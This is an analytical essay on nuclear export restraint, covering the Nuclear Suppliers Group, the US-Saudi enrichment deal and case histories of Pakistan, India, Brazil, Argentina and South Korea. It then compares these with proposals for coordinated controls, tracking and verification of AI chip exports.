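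Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 divided several of the largest suppliers. That August, Russia alone blocked the final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference because the document called for the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station to be returned to Ukrainian control, according to VOA's *NPT Remains Strong Despite Russia's Obstruction*, an American government editorial. Russia could also have blocked any decision in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which acts only by consensus.

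The group's technical work has continued. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), made on behalf of the group's Argentine chair, reports that members agreed changes to the control lists after each plenary from 2023 to 2025. In 2024 they also finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and left the arrangements they had examined unchanged. The thirty-fourth plenary met in Cape Town in July 2025, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2025) counted 48 participating governments. Russia still supports the group in public, though the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations has warned against "unfounded restrictions" on legitimate trade.

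The members' continued agreement is encouraging only up to a point, because they have agreed where it was easy to do so. Russia sells more reactors abroad than any other country and benefits from lists that bind its competitors, and a new entry for a valve or a machine tool seldom threatens anyone's important interests. The members have made no visible progress on India, Pakistan or China's reactor sales, but these disputes were deadlocked well before the war.

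### Enrichment in Saudi Arabia

The newest challenge to the guidelines is a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, which could lead to an enrichment plant there. Saudi Arabia belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has full-scope safeguards, so it satisfies the 1992 rule, but it may not meet the 2011 criteria.

The United States and Saudi Arabia will spend two years studying whether enrichment makes sense. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent and, after a second study, to just under 20 per cent. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Saudi leaders have said they would seek a bomb if Iran got one.

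Washington also dropped its demand for an Additional Protocol, which it had pressed the suppliers to require. Instead, the IAEA would carry out extra inspections under a special agreement, only at sites where the two countries work together. Inspectors would get no new powers to search elsewhere for a secret plant like Iraq's.

A contributor to *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of views from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, concludes that a transfer would go against the guidelines unless Saudi Arabia accepted further measures. American officials might answer that the special agreement counts as one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" the text allows. That would stretch a clause written for Brazil and Argentina, and the words "pending this" suggest a country on its way to the protocol rather than one that refuses it. Export controls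 are also a difficulty, because the administration admits in its own assessment, which the Arms Control Association quotes, that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". The agreement transfers no enrichment technology by itself, so the United States has not yet departed from the criteria, though it has made doing so easier.

Another contributor to the Columbia collection finds the text reassuring because Saudi Arabia would have to work with American companies and Washington would keep an effective veto over enrichment. Without the agreement, Saudi Arabia might turn to China or Russia, which could set looser conditions. Exporters have used this argument since the 1970s, but the evidence for it is thin in this case. Both countries already cooperate with Saudi Arabia, but neither has supplied it with enrichment technology, and the 2011 criteria apply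 to them too. Russia also earns money from long-term fuel contracts, which a customer with its own enrichment plant would not need.

If suppliers make an exception for one buyer, others will probably ask for the same terms. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but it can seek new talks if a neighbour gets a better deal.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to oppose the agreement (Al-Monitor, *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). The margin was even narrower than in the 1980 vote on fuel for Tarapur. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicted that the agreement would enter into force that month but that the incoming Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could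 make it difficult to carry out. Because of the two-year study, the decision on enrichment will probably fall to the next president.

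## Did export restraint slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The argument over Saudi Arabia rests on the old assumption that what suppliers agree to sell affects which countries end up with nuclear weapons. The assumption is hard to test because nobody can observe what a refused buyer would have done with the plant it wanted.

### Refusals that leave no record

Comparing countries that were refused sensitive technology with those that received it can hide the effect of export restraint, because suppliers mostly refuse the buyers they distrust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries want a reprocessing plant. Four are determined to build a bomb, and the other 16 want fuel. Suppliers refuse the four and sell to the rest. Two of the refused countries build a bomb anyway and none of the supplied countries does, so refusal appears to increase proliferation. But if all four would have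 succeeded with an imported plant, the refusals halved the number of new nuclear powers.

Some refusals also leave no record, because a company that expects its government to deny a licence doesn't bid, and a buyer that expects a refusal doesn't ask. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, describes a similar problem with American sanctions, a different tool from export restraint. He argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but that the threat of them deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one, so the visible cases are mostly failures.

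It is just as easy to give restraint too much credit, because a country whose plant was cancelled might not have built a bomb anyway. Only a handful of countries have ever acquired the technology to make bomb material, and Volpe (2015) points out in *Proliferation Persuasion* that they have tended to delay or forgo building weapons with it.

### Supplier competition and the number of nuclear powers

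The broadest study is Gheorghe's work on the nuclear market. She argues that only great powers can organise suppliers into a cartel, and that they do this best when there is one great power and worst when several are bitter rivals.

India played suppliers off against each other in the 1950s, before they had formed a cartel. Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. They also told Britain about their talks with France, and Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor. By 1964 India was separating plutonium in a plant that an American company had helped to design.

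To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Gheorghe compiled a chronology of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, using twenty archives, dozens of interviews and sources in eight languages. She identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared the trade with the number of nuclear-armed states.

| Period | New nuclear-armed states | Average interval |
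|---|---|---|
| 1945–74, before the suppliers' group | 7 | About 4 years |
| 1975–90 | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | 1 (South Africa gave its weapons up) | 24 years |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell steeply after 1975. Gheorghe counts twelve countries that, between 1975 and 1980, were seeking a bomb or had or were seeking the ability to build one quickly. She finds that by 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still seeking that ability.

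The timing fits her argument, but the numbers are very small. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all began work on nuclear weapons during the Second World War, before there was a nuclear market. Excluding them, four countries got the bomb between the market's start in the early 1950s and 1974, or one every five or six years. That is close to the rate in the next period, one every eight years.

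Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks other causes explain the trend more easily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gained members, whole regions declared themselves free of nuclear weapons, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to adopt export controls. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which exports were dangerous. This last explanation competes with Gheorghe's theory about great powers, but restraint is still a cause of the trend. In Early's other explanations, restraint is only part of the cause or not a cause at all. Gheorghe's figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because they describe trends without controlling for other causes.

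Gheorghe also credits the Nuclear Suppliers Group with stricter rules than it had. She writes that its members agreed after 1991 to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, but the guidelines still called only for "restraint". She calls the early group "highly effective", although it held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991. Stewart calls it "incomplete" in those years and blames France's refusal of full-scope safeguards. With that dispute unresolved, the suppliers stopped meeting, so they had no common controls on dual-use goods and no agreed way to share information about suspicious buyers. Gheorghe's trade figures cannot settle this disagreement, because they cover only whole facilities and leave out the separate parts from which Pakistan assembled its centrifuge plant.

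North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan. Gheorghe takes this as evidence that the group worked, since they had to go to a supplier outside it. She may be right, but her claim is hard to test if a buyer's failure and its success elsewhere both count in the group's favour. A better test is her prediction that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia will weaken the group and make nuclear weapons spread faster. Early would allow 10 to 20 years for this. The American agreement with Saudi Arabia fits her forecast that suppliers would compete for Saudi Arabia's business by offering looser terms, though nobody has yet sold the country an enrichment plant.

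### Suppliers that want to help

Gheorghe assumes that suppliers mainly want market share. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) used a new dataset on sensitive nuclear transfers and found that strategic motives explained them better than economic ones. A government was more likely to help a country that threatened a shared enemy, and less likely to help one over which it could project military power. In the earlier sales example, some suppliers would therefore count the harm from a sale as negative, meaning that they see it as a benefit.

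A suppliers' group can set common terms of sale to keep companies from undercutting each other, but those terms won't stop a government that wants the buyer to have a bomb. China, then outside the group, is widely believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s.

In a companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found that countries that received sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This is the most direct statistical support for restraint, since it suggests that such exports contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. But countries that seek this help often already want a bomb, and some suppliers choose them for that reason. Researchers can account for a buyer's rivals and wealth in a statistical model, but they can only guess at how determined its leaders were.

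### Building centrifuges at home

R. Scott Kemp rejects the idea that most countries need foreign help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviews the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries and argues that even many developing countries could now build a simple centrifuge themselves. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that he thinks policymakers rely too much on restricting access to technology and calls the belief behind this policy "misguided".

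A simple centrifuge is enough because a government can make up for its poor performance by building more of them or running them longer. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and producing enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb takes very roughly 5,000 of them. A plant with 2,000 centrifuges that each do 5 units a year would finish in six months. If export controls leave the country with a cruder design that does 1 unit a year, the same number of centrifuges would take two and a half years, which is a useful delay, though it wouldn't prevent the country from making the uranium.

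Kemp's critics can point to what countries did. Carnegie (2010), summarising a discussion with Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, wrote that those who pursue nuclear weapons "rarely generate programs on their own". Gheorghe finds that every country that acquired the bomb combined several routes, such as home development, trade, smuggling and joint projects. However, frequent imports don't prove that imports were necessary, because a government that can buy a part will usually do so even if it could eventually make one.

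The organisation that receives the technology also matters. Kemp concedes some points about Iraq and Libya, and Libya is the clearest exception to his argument. It bought centrifuges from the Khan network but never managed to run a working plant. Libya had so few engineers that its chances of building one probably depended on access to foreign parts and advice. Kemp's argument is more convincing for India or Brazil.

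### What four buyers did next

The cases of Pakistan, Brazil, India and Argentina are more informative than the totals. Governments kept most of the budgets secret, so lost time and wasted projects are easier to compare than spending.

| Buyer | What suppliers denied | What the buyer did next | How long it took | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant, 1978 | Continued its centrifuge programme with separately bought parts | Highly enriched uranium in 1983, plutonium around 1998 | About two decades without plutonium for weapons |
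| Brazil | Centrifuges, from the mid-1970s | Bought the jet nozzle, then began a secret programme in 1978 | Announced that it could enrich uranium in 1987 | An imported process that never worked commercially |
| India | Canadian help after 1974, later American fuel | Completed and copied reactors, found other suppliers | Second Rajasthan reactor took 13 years, the first 8 | Far less nuclear power than planned |
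| Argentina | American enriched uranium, from the late 1970s | Built a secret enrichment plant | Announced it in 1983, after about 5 years | A plant that produced little |

Critics of export controls usually mention Pakistan first. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates Pakistan's decision to start a weapons programme to 1972 and finds that its leaders decided to speed up the work in 1975 and again in 1977. By her chronology, Pakistan could deliver a bomb by aircraft in 1986. France's cancellation therefore came after Pakistan had chosen and accelerated the uranium route, and did little to slow it. The plutonium route took much longer, with production for weapons beginning only around 1998, though Pakistan had lacked an uninspected reactor as well as a large reprocessing plant.

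India already had plutonium and had exploded a device when suppliers restricted exports to it, so they could no longer deny it the basic capability. They did slow its reactor construction. Canada had helped India build the first reactor at Rajasthan in about eight years. It withdrew when the second was only partly built, and Indian engineers finished it in 1981, thirteen years after construction began. In the 1980s the government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but reached less than 3,000. Shortages of money and poor management also slowed the programme. The delays mainly affected electricity generation, while the research centre near Bombay built Dhruva, a larger reactor for weapons plutonium, by 1985.

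### Argentina's enrichment plant

On 18 November 1983, three weeks before an elected government replaced the military one, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. A state-owned company, INVAP, had built a gaseous diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Work had begun in 1978, and American intelligence had missed it.

Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran the Argentine atomic energy commission, presented the plant as a response to American supply policy. Argentina had relied on American enriched uranium for its research reactors and for those it hoped to export. The 1978 American law made further supplies depend on full-scope safeguards, which Argentina refused. The dates support Castro Madero's explanation, and so does the choice of technology, because gaseous diffusion was an old method that used a lot of electricity and appealed mainly to countries that could not buy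 anything better.

He also had a motive for blaming Washington, because the programme was easier to defend as defiance of foreign pressure than as a way to keep the option of a bomb open. West Germany had promised an enrichment plant to Argentina's rival, Brazil, in 1975. No public evidence shows that Argentina ever decided to build a weapon. The American refusal probably determined when and how Argentina pursued enrichment, but the country's nuclear officials had wanted an independent industry for decades.

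The refusal also failed to make Argentina accept inspectors, because Argentina could buy from other suppliers. In 1979 it ordered a power reactor from West Germany's Kraftwerk Union and a heavy-water plant from the Swiss company Sulzer. Canada had offered a reactor for several hundred million dollars less but wanted full-scope safeguards. Argentina seems to have been willing to pay the difference to avoid them, though it also wanted more than one supplier. Pilcaniyeu never reached its planned output, and Argentina stopped running it around the end of the 1980s.

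### Did restraint prevent any weapons?

South Korea provides the best evidence that export restraint slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1969 President Richard Nixon began to reduce American forces in Asia, and President Park Chung-hee responded by seeking at least the means to build a bomb quickly. He wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence analysts thought he could have a weapon within ten years.

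According to Gheorghe, France agreed to withdraw if it received compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Park gave up the French plant. The United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. Its scientists continued small enrichment experiments but soon realised these could not yield enough material for a bomb. By 1981 a new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had ended the effort.

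An agreement among three suppliers stopped the French sale, with the help of American influence over South Korea, which depended on the United States for its defence. The group's rules would have allowed the sale under safeguards, so Gheorghe gives them too much credit by treating this as a success for the suppliers' cartel. South Korea also changed leaders, and the new one, Chun, needed American support. Restraint was probably necessary, but few other buyers were so exposed to pressure.

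Gheorghe's second example of success, Romania, is less persuasive. In 1978, the year the group published its guidelines, a French company sold Romania hot cells, which are shielded chambers where technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler, ordered technicians to extract plutonium in 1983, and they succeeded on a small scale two years later. Romania could not get help to build a full-sized plant. But the revolution of 1989 removed Ceaușescu, who wanted the plant, so it is impossible to know what suppliers' refusals would have achieved on their own.

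The publisher's description of Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* goes further and says that Brazil and Iraq met "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline". This is hard to accept for Brazil in 1975, since West Germany sold it a complete fuel cycle two months after the London talks began. Iraq bought machine tools and centrifuge drawings from companies in the supplier countries until the Gulf War. Neither country built a bomb, but in both cases politics or war intervened before export controls had a clear chance to work.

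The evidence that export restraint alone stopped any country from building nuclear weapons is weak. There is fairly good evidence that restraint combined with other pressure stopped South Korea, but the evidence for other countries is uncertain.

### How much time did it buy?

Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) looks at the "secondary effects" of export controls named in its title. A government may eventually get the technology but lose years, and perhaps some of its enthusiasm.

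*Nuclear Decisions* (Koch 2023) explains why delaying a weapons programme can matter. About two dozen countries have decided at some point to pursue a bomb, but few raced for it. Their leaders sped programmes up, slowed them down or abandoned them as international constraints tightened and as soldiers and scientists gave them new advice. Each year of delay therefore gives a leader, or a successor, another chance to abandon the programme.

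Delay can turn into prevention, because a government may give up its programme before it has built a bomb. If a government has a 5 per cent chance of giving up each year and needs ten years to build a bomb, the chance that it gives up first is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If export controls add five years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. This benefit depends entirely on whether politics might lead the government to give up, and if it never will, the controls only delay the bomb by five years.

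Argentina and Brazil fit this reasoning well. Both were still some way from a bomb when civilians replaced their military governments in the 1980s. Koch notes that Brazil gave up its pursuit although the threats it faced had hardly changed. Pakistan is a poor fit because governments of every kind continued the programme. Its leaders slowed the programme in 1989 only when they thought they had enough to deter an attack, and perhaps also because they wanted to reassure Washington.

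It is much harder to say how many years restraint added. Koch's statistical work on decisions to speed up nuclear programmes points to domestic causes. More militarised governments were less likely to speed up their programmes, and those with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to. She also finds that India's programme slowed markedly in the mid- to late 1970s, while its rivals were making progress. Suppliers were refusing to help India at the time, but Prime Minister Morarji Desai was also less interested in the bomb than Indira Gandhi had been. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose argument Koch discusses, blames many slow programmes on leaders who interfered with their scientists. Any of these factors may explain why a programme takes twenty years.

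Even so, there is better evidence that export restraint delayed nuclear projects than that it prevented proliferation. The delay to India's second Rajasthan reactor, Pakistan's late start on plutonium and Brazil's detour through jet-nozzle enrichment each followed a specific refusal to export. None of these cases shows that a country got its first bomb later, because Pakistan had another route to one and India had already tested.

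### Did refusals drive programmes underground?

Critics of export controls argue that a refused buyer learns to do without suppliers and inspectors. An imported plant would at least have come with safeguards, whereas a government can hide one it builds itself. Argentina is the strongest case for this view, because the secret plant followed within months of the refusal and the man in charge linked the two. Brazil is nearly as strong a case, although it had wanted centrifuges since the 1950s.

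The order of events in Pakistan was different. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and began work at home before France cancelled anything, and Pakistan could hardly have run a bomb programme in the open. Refusals changed how Pakistan bought things. Each new control, like the British one on inverters, gave its agents a reason to use other countries and to order unfinished parts. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, a general account of this behaviour in *Strategic Trade Review*, argues that officials usually react to smugglers' methods instead of anticipating them.

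There is good evidence that refusals to export encouraged self-reliance and made some programmes more secretive, but the evidence that they made countries want a bomb is weak. Selling the technology would not always have been safer either. West Germany sold Brazil an enrichment process under safeguards, and Brazil still started a secret programme three years later.

The secrecy did not always last. President José Sarney of Brazil visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and the next year he showed President Raúl Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's centrifuge plant. In 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear material and to let the IAEA inspect all of it, which suppliers had been asking them to do since the 1970s.

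## Could the countries that make AI chips form a similar group?

Some writers on AI policy hope that the countries that make AI chips will jointly restrain exports of them, as the London suppliers tried to do with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these specialised chips running together for months, and only a few companies can make them. The United States has restricted sales of them since 2022, mainly to hold back China, and has persuaded or pressed some allies to do the same. But the chipmaking countries have never agreed on common conditions of sale like the nuclear suppliers' conditions of 1978.

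### Who makes an AI chip

American companies design most of the chips used for AI. Nvidia sells the most but has no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's chips, using lithography machines that print circuits onto discs of silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. A factory can get partway to the same detail with ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. The finished processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working.

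| Step | Main companies | Home countries | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | One maker |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | A few makers of each type |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Nvidia has most of the market |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC had about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 |
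| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three main makers, with SK Hynix above half in 2025 |

This concentration is the best argument for a chip suppliers' group. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all of which he counts as allies. AI chips also make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so controls on them would not affect ordinary electronics.

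The comparison is a little too favourable to chips. Dual-use goods include pumps and machine tools, which many companies make for ordinary industry, but the London suppliers argued mostly about whole enrichment and reprocessing plants. Only a handful of countries could sell those plants in 1975, and two competitors, France and West Germany, were enough to make restraint difficult.

Chip suppliers have an advantage over nuclear suppliers because a chip factory needs every step of the process, so one government can hold up production by refusing to export one machine. When Pakistan lost its reprocessing plant, it already had another route to a bomb through centrifuges. China has no comparable alternative to EUV machines, though its factories are getting what they can from DUV and its engineers are trying to build their own EUV machines.

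### Four years of changing rules

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them. A year later the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), tightened the rules and extended them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences to export some DUV machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

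The United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this claim to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted Dutch and Japanese exports because those governments had their own controls.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered nearly the whole world. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, the rule divided countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under American arms embargoes, and a large middle group that faced limits on how many chips each country could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Fudan University, it considered another worldwide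 scheme in early 2026, with licences that depended on how much computing power a company wanted, but withdrew it.

Meanwhile the United States had reopened sales to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming refusal. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers had received, and an American laboratory had to test samples before shipment. The chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits this arrangement to President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

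China then held back the imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Chinese authorities were approving deliveries one at a time while domestic chips took over the market. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

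The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule also restricts exports to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

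The London Guidelines stayed the same for fourteen years, which was too long. American chip policy, by contrast, changes too often, and an ally that agreed to copy it in January 2025 would have had to change its own policy at least twice since then.

### A deadline for allies

US senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

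China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the US MATCH Act could end the company's business there and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten, beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported the Dutch and European objections in detail in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

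Supporters of the bill have a reasonable case. American toolmakers already face stricter rules, so a Dutch or Japanese competitor can take the orders they give up, as Borsig took over from Allis-Chalmers in India. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that allies often lack powers like America's but can generally control some advanced chips and equipment if they choose to. If so, the allies' rules are looser partly because they are reluctant to tighten them, and three years of persuasion have not changed that.

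To bring France in, Kissinger promised in 1975 that decisions would be made by consensus and that existing contracts would be left alone. The MATCH Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It would give allies a deadline instead of a veto, and would also restrict the servicing of machines that China has already bought. This may produce stricter rules faster than negotiation would. But the Dutch already accept much of the policy and object mainly to Washington making the decision for them, so the bill could make a cooperative supplier resentful, as Carter's public demands did with Schmidt.

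### Chips that reach China anyway

Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control where its chips go after a sale, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

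Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts its history, drawing partly on reporting by *The New York Times*. Three weeks after the United States barred sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide in October 2023, a newly created firm in Singapore took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, for which it needed no licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

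Huang testified that Nvidia had learned Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but according to McGuire, the company reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

Nobody has established how many chips were diverted. Huang did not give senators a number, and McGuire considers this the most important question the hearings left open. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the diversion fairly small, but that is no longer a safe assumption. It is also hard to say how much smuggling added to what China could get openly, because Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad for years and Washington licensed the H200s now in Hong Kong.

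### Proposals for a chip agreement

Belfield would build on the existing controls to create a "Secure Chips Agreement", which he models on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He imagines it in four stages:

- Governments give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies.
- Suppliers document each change of ownership, and auditors make random physical checks.
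- Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as ways to verify their location.
- Members stop selling large quantities to any country that does not meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

In his view, the threat to withhold chips works because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company cut off from supplies soon falls behind. Selling chips is more like selling reactor fuel, which the United States controlled in the 1970s, than selling a reactor, because the buyer has to keep coming back. But such control may not last, since the American fuel monopoly ended once Europe had built its own enrichment plants.

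*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has the narrower aim of keeping AI chips, which it compares to uranium, from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track shipments and inventories, warn one another about suspicious orders, verify that owners dispose of old chips, and use firmware to report where each chip is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect these measures to restrain China or the United States. For that they rely on deterrence, meaning each power's ability to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

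Both plans refer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but neither copies it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is the closer of the two in form. It proposes shared control lists that each government would enforce through its own licences. This structure comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty governments that coordinates controls on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar is unlikely to adopt such lists, because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

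### Thresholds that go out of date

The trigger list covers items whose importance depends on physics. A centrifuge needs roughly the same electrical frequency today as it did in 1978, so Britain's frequency range for inverters lasted. Chip rules, by contrast, depend on performance, which keeps rising.

The United States measures chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The rules of 2022 and 2023 set their main threshold at 4,800, just below the score of Nvidia's A100. By January 2026 the United States was willing to consider selling China chips that scored up to 21,000, more than four times the earlier threshold. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000,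 remained above the limit.

Companies also design chips to stay under a threshold, whereas running a reprocessing plant 10 per cent slower would not make it acceptable to export. The 2022 rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia slowed that connection and kept selling to China until the 2023 rule removed the condition.

A group that works by consensus would find it difficult to keep a chip threshold up to date. The nuclear suppliers negotiated for seven years over their 2011 criteria. If the best chips double in performance every two years, they improve about elevenfold in seven years, and a threshold set at the start would cover ordinary hardware by the end. One answer is to agree on a formula instead of a number. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued for a "rolling technical threshold"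 that would move as Chinese chips improved. Members would then have to agree on what Chinese factories could make, which is a matter for intelligence agencies and easy to dispute, but they would not have to negotiate a new limit each year.

### Checking where chips are and what they do

The London suppliers could require inspection because the IAEA already existed. Its inspectors knew how to count uranium and plutonium, and buyers were used to being inspected. No agency inspects AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls rely on three abilities that they do not provide: checking how a buyer uses the chips, detecting diversion through other countries, and keeping restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips.

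Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, because a factory can number each chip, while a few per cent of plutonium can be lost in a plant's pipes. A trusted server can also check a chip's location remotely, by sending a coded message that only that chip can answer and measuring how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This would have been useful at Megaspeed, where the supplier had no right to inspect. A smuggler might still remove the chip's secret key or disable the feature, so Belfield proposes that inspectors examine random chips for tampering.

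A customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia remotely, so knowing where a chip is located is not enough to know who is using it. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because plutonium is useful only to someone who has it. To address remote use, the November 2026 rule also limits rented computing power above 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H200s), in one data centre or several linked ones. But the American government mostly depends on the data centre's owner to find out who the customers are and who owns those customers.

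Observing what a customer does with the chips is harder still. One method Belfield describes is sending challenges to randomly chosen chips. Chips that fail to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. An inspector could learn that the chips were in use without seeing the customer's data. Like IAEA safeguards, this method would at best detect a violation after it had begun. Taking the chips back would also not remove a model that the customer had already finished training.

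### What would full-scope safeguards mean for chips?

If suppliers applied the 1992 rule to chips, a country that wanted to import any advanced chips would have to open all its large data centres to inspection, including those using chips it had made itself. Project safeguards would cover only the imported chips.

Belfield's fourth stage resembles the full-scope rule, since a country's access would depend on its overall compliance. He compares it to Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in his summary stops members from exporting to countries that do not comply with safeguards. For over twenty years, suppliers read the article much more narrowly and required inspections only of what they had sold. Anyone drafting a chip agreement would need to specify whether access depends on a country's overall compliance or only on how it treats the chips it imports.

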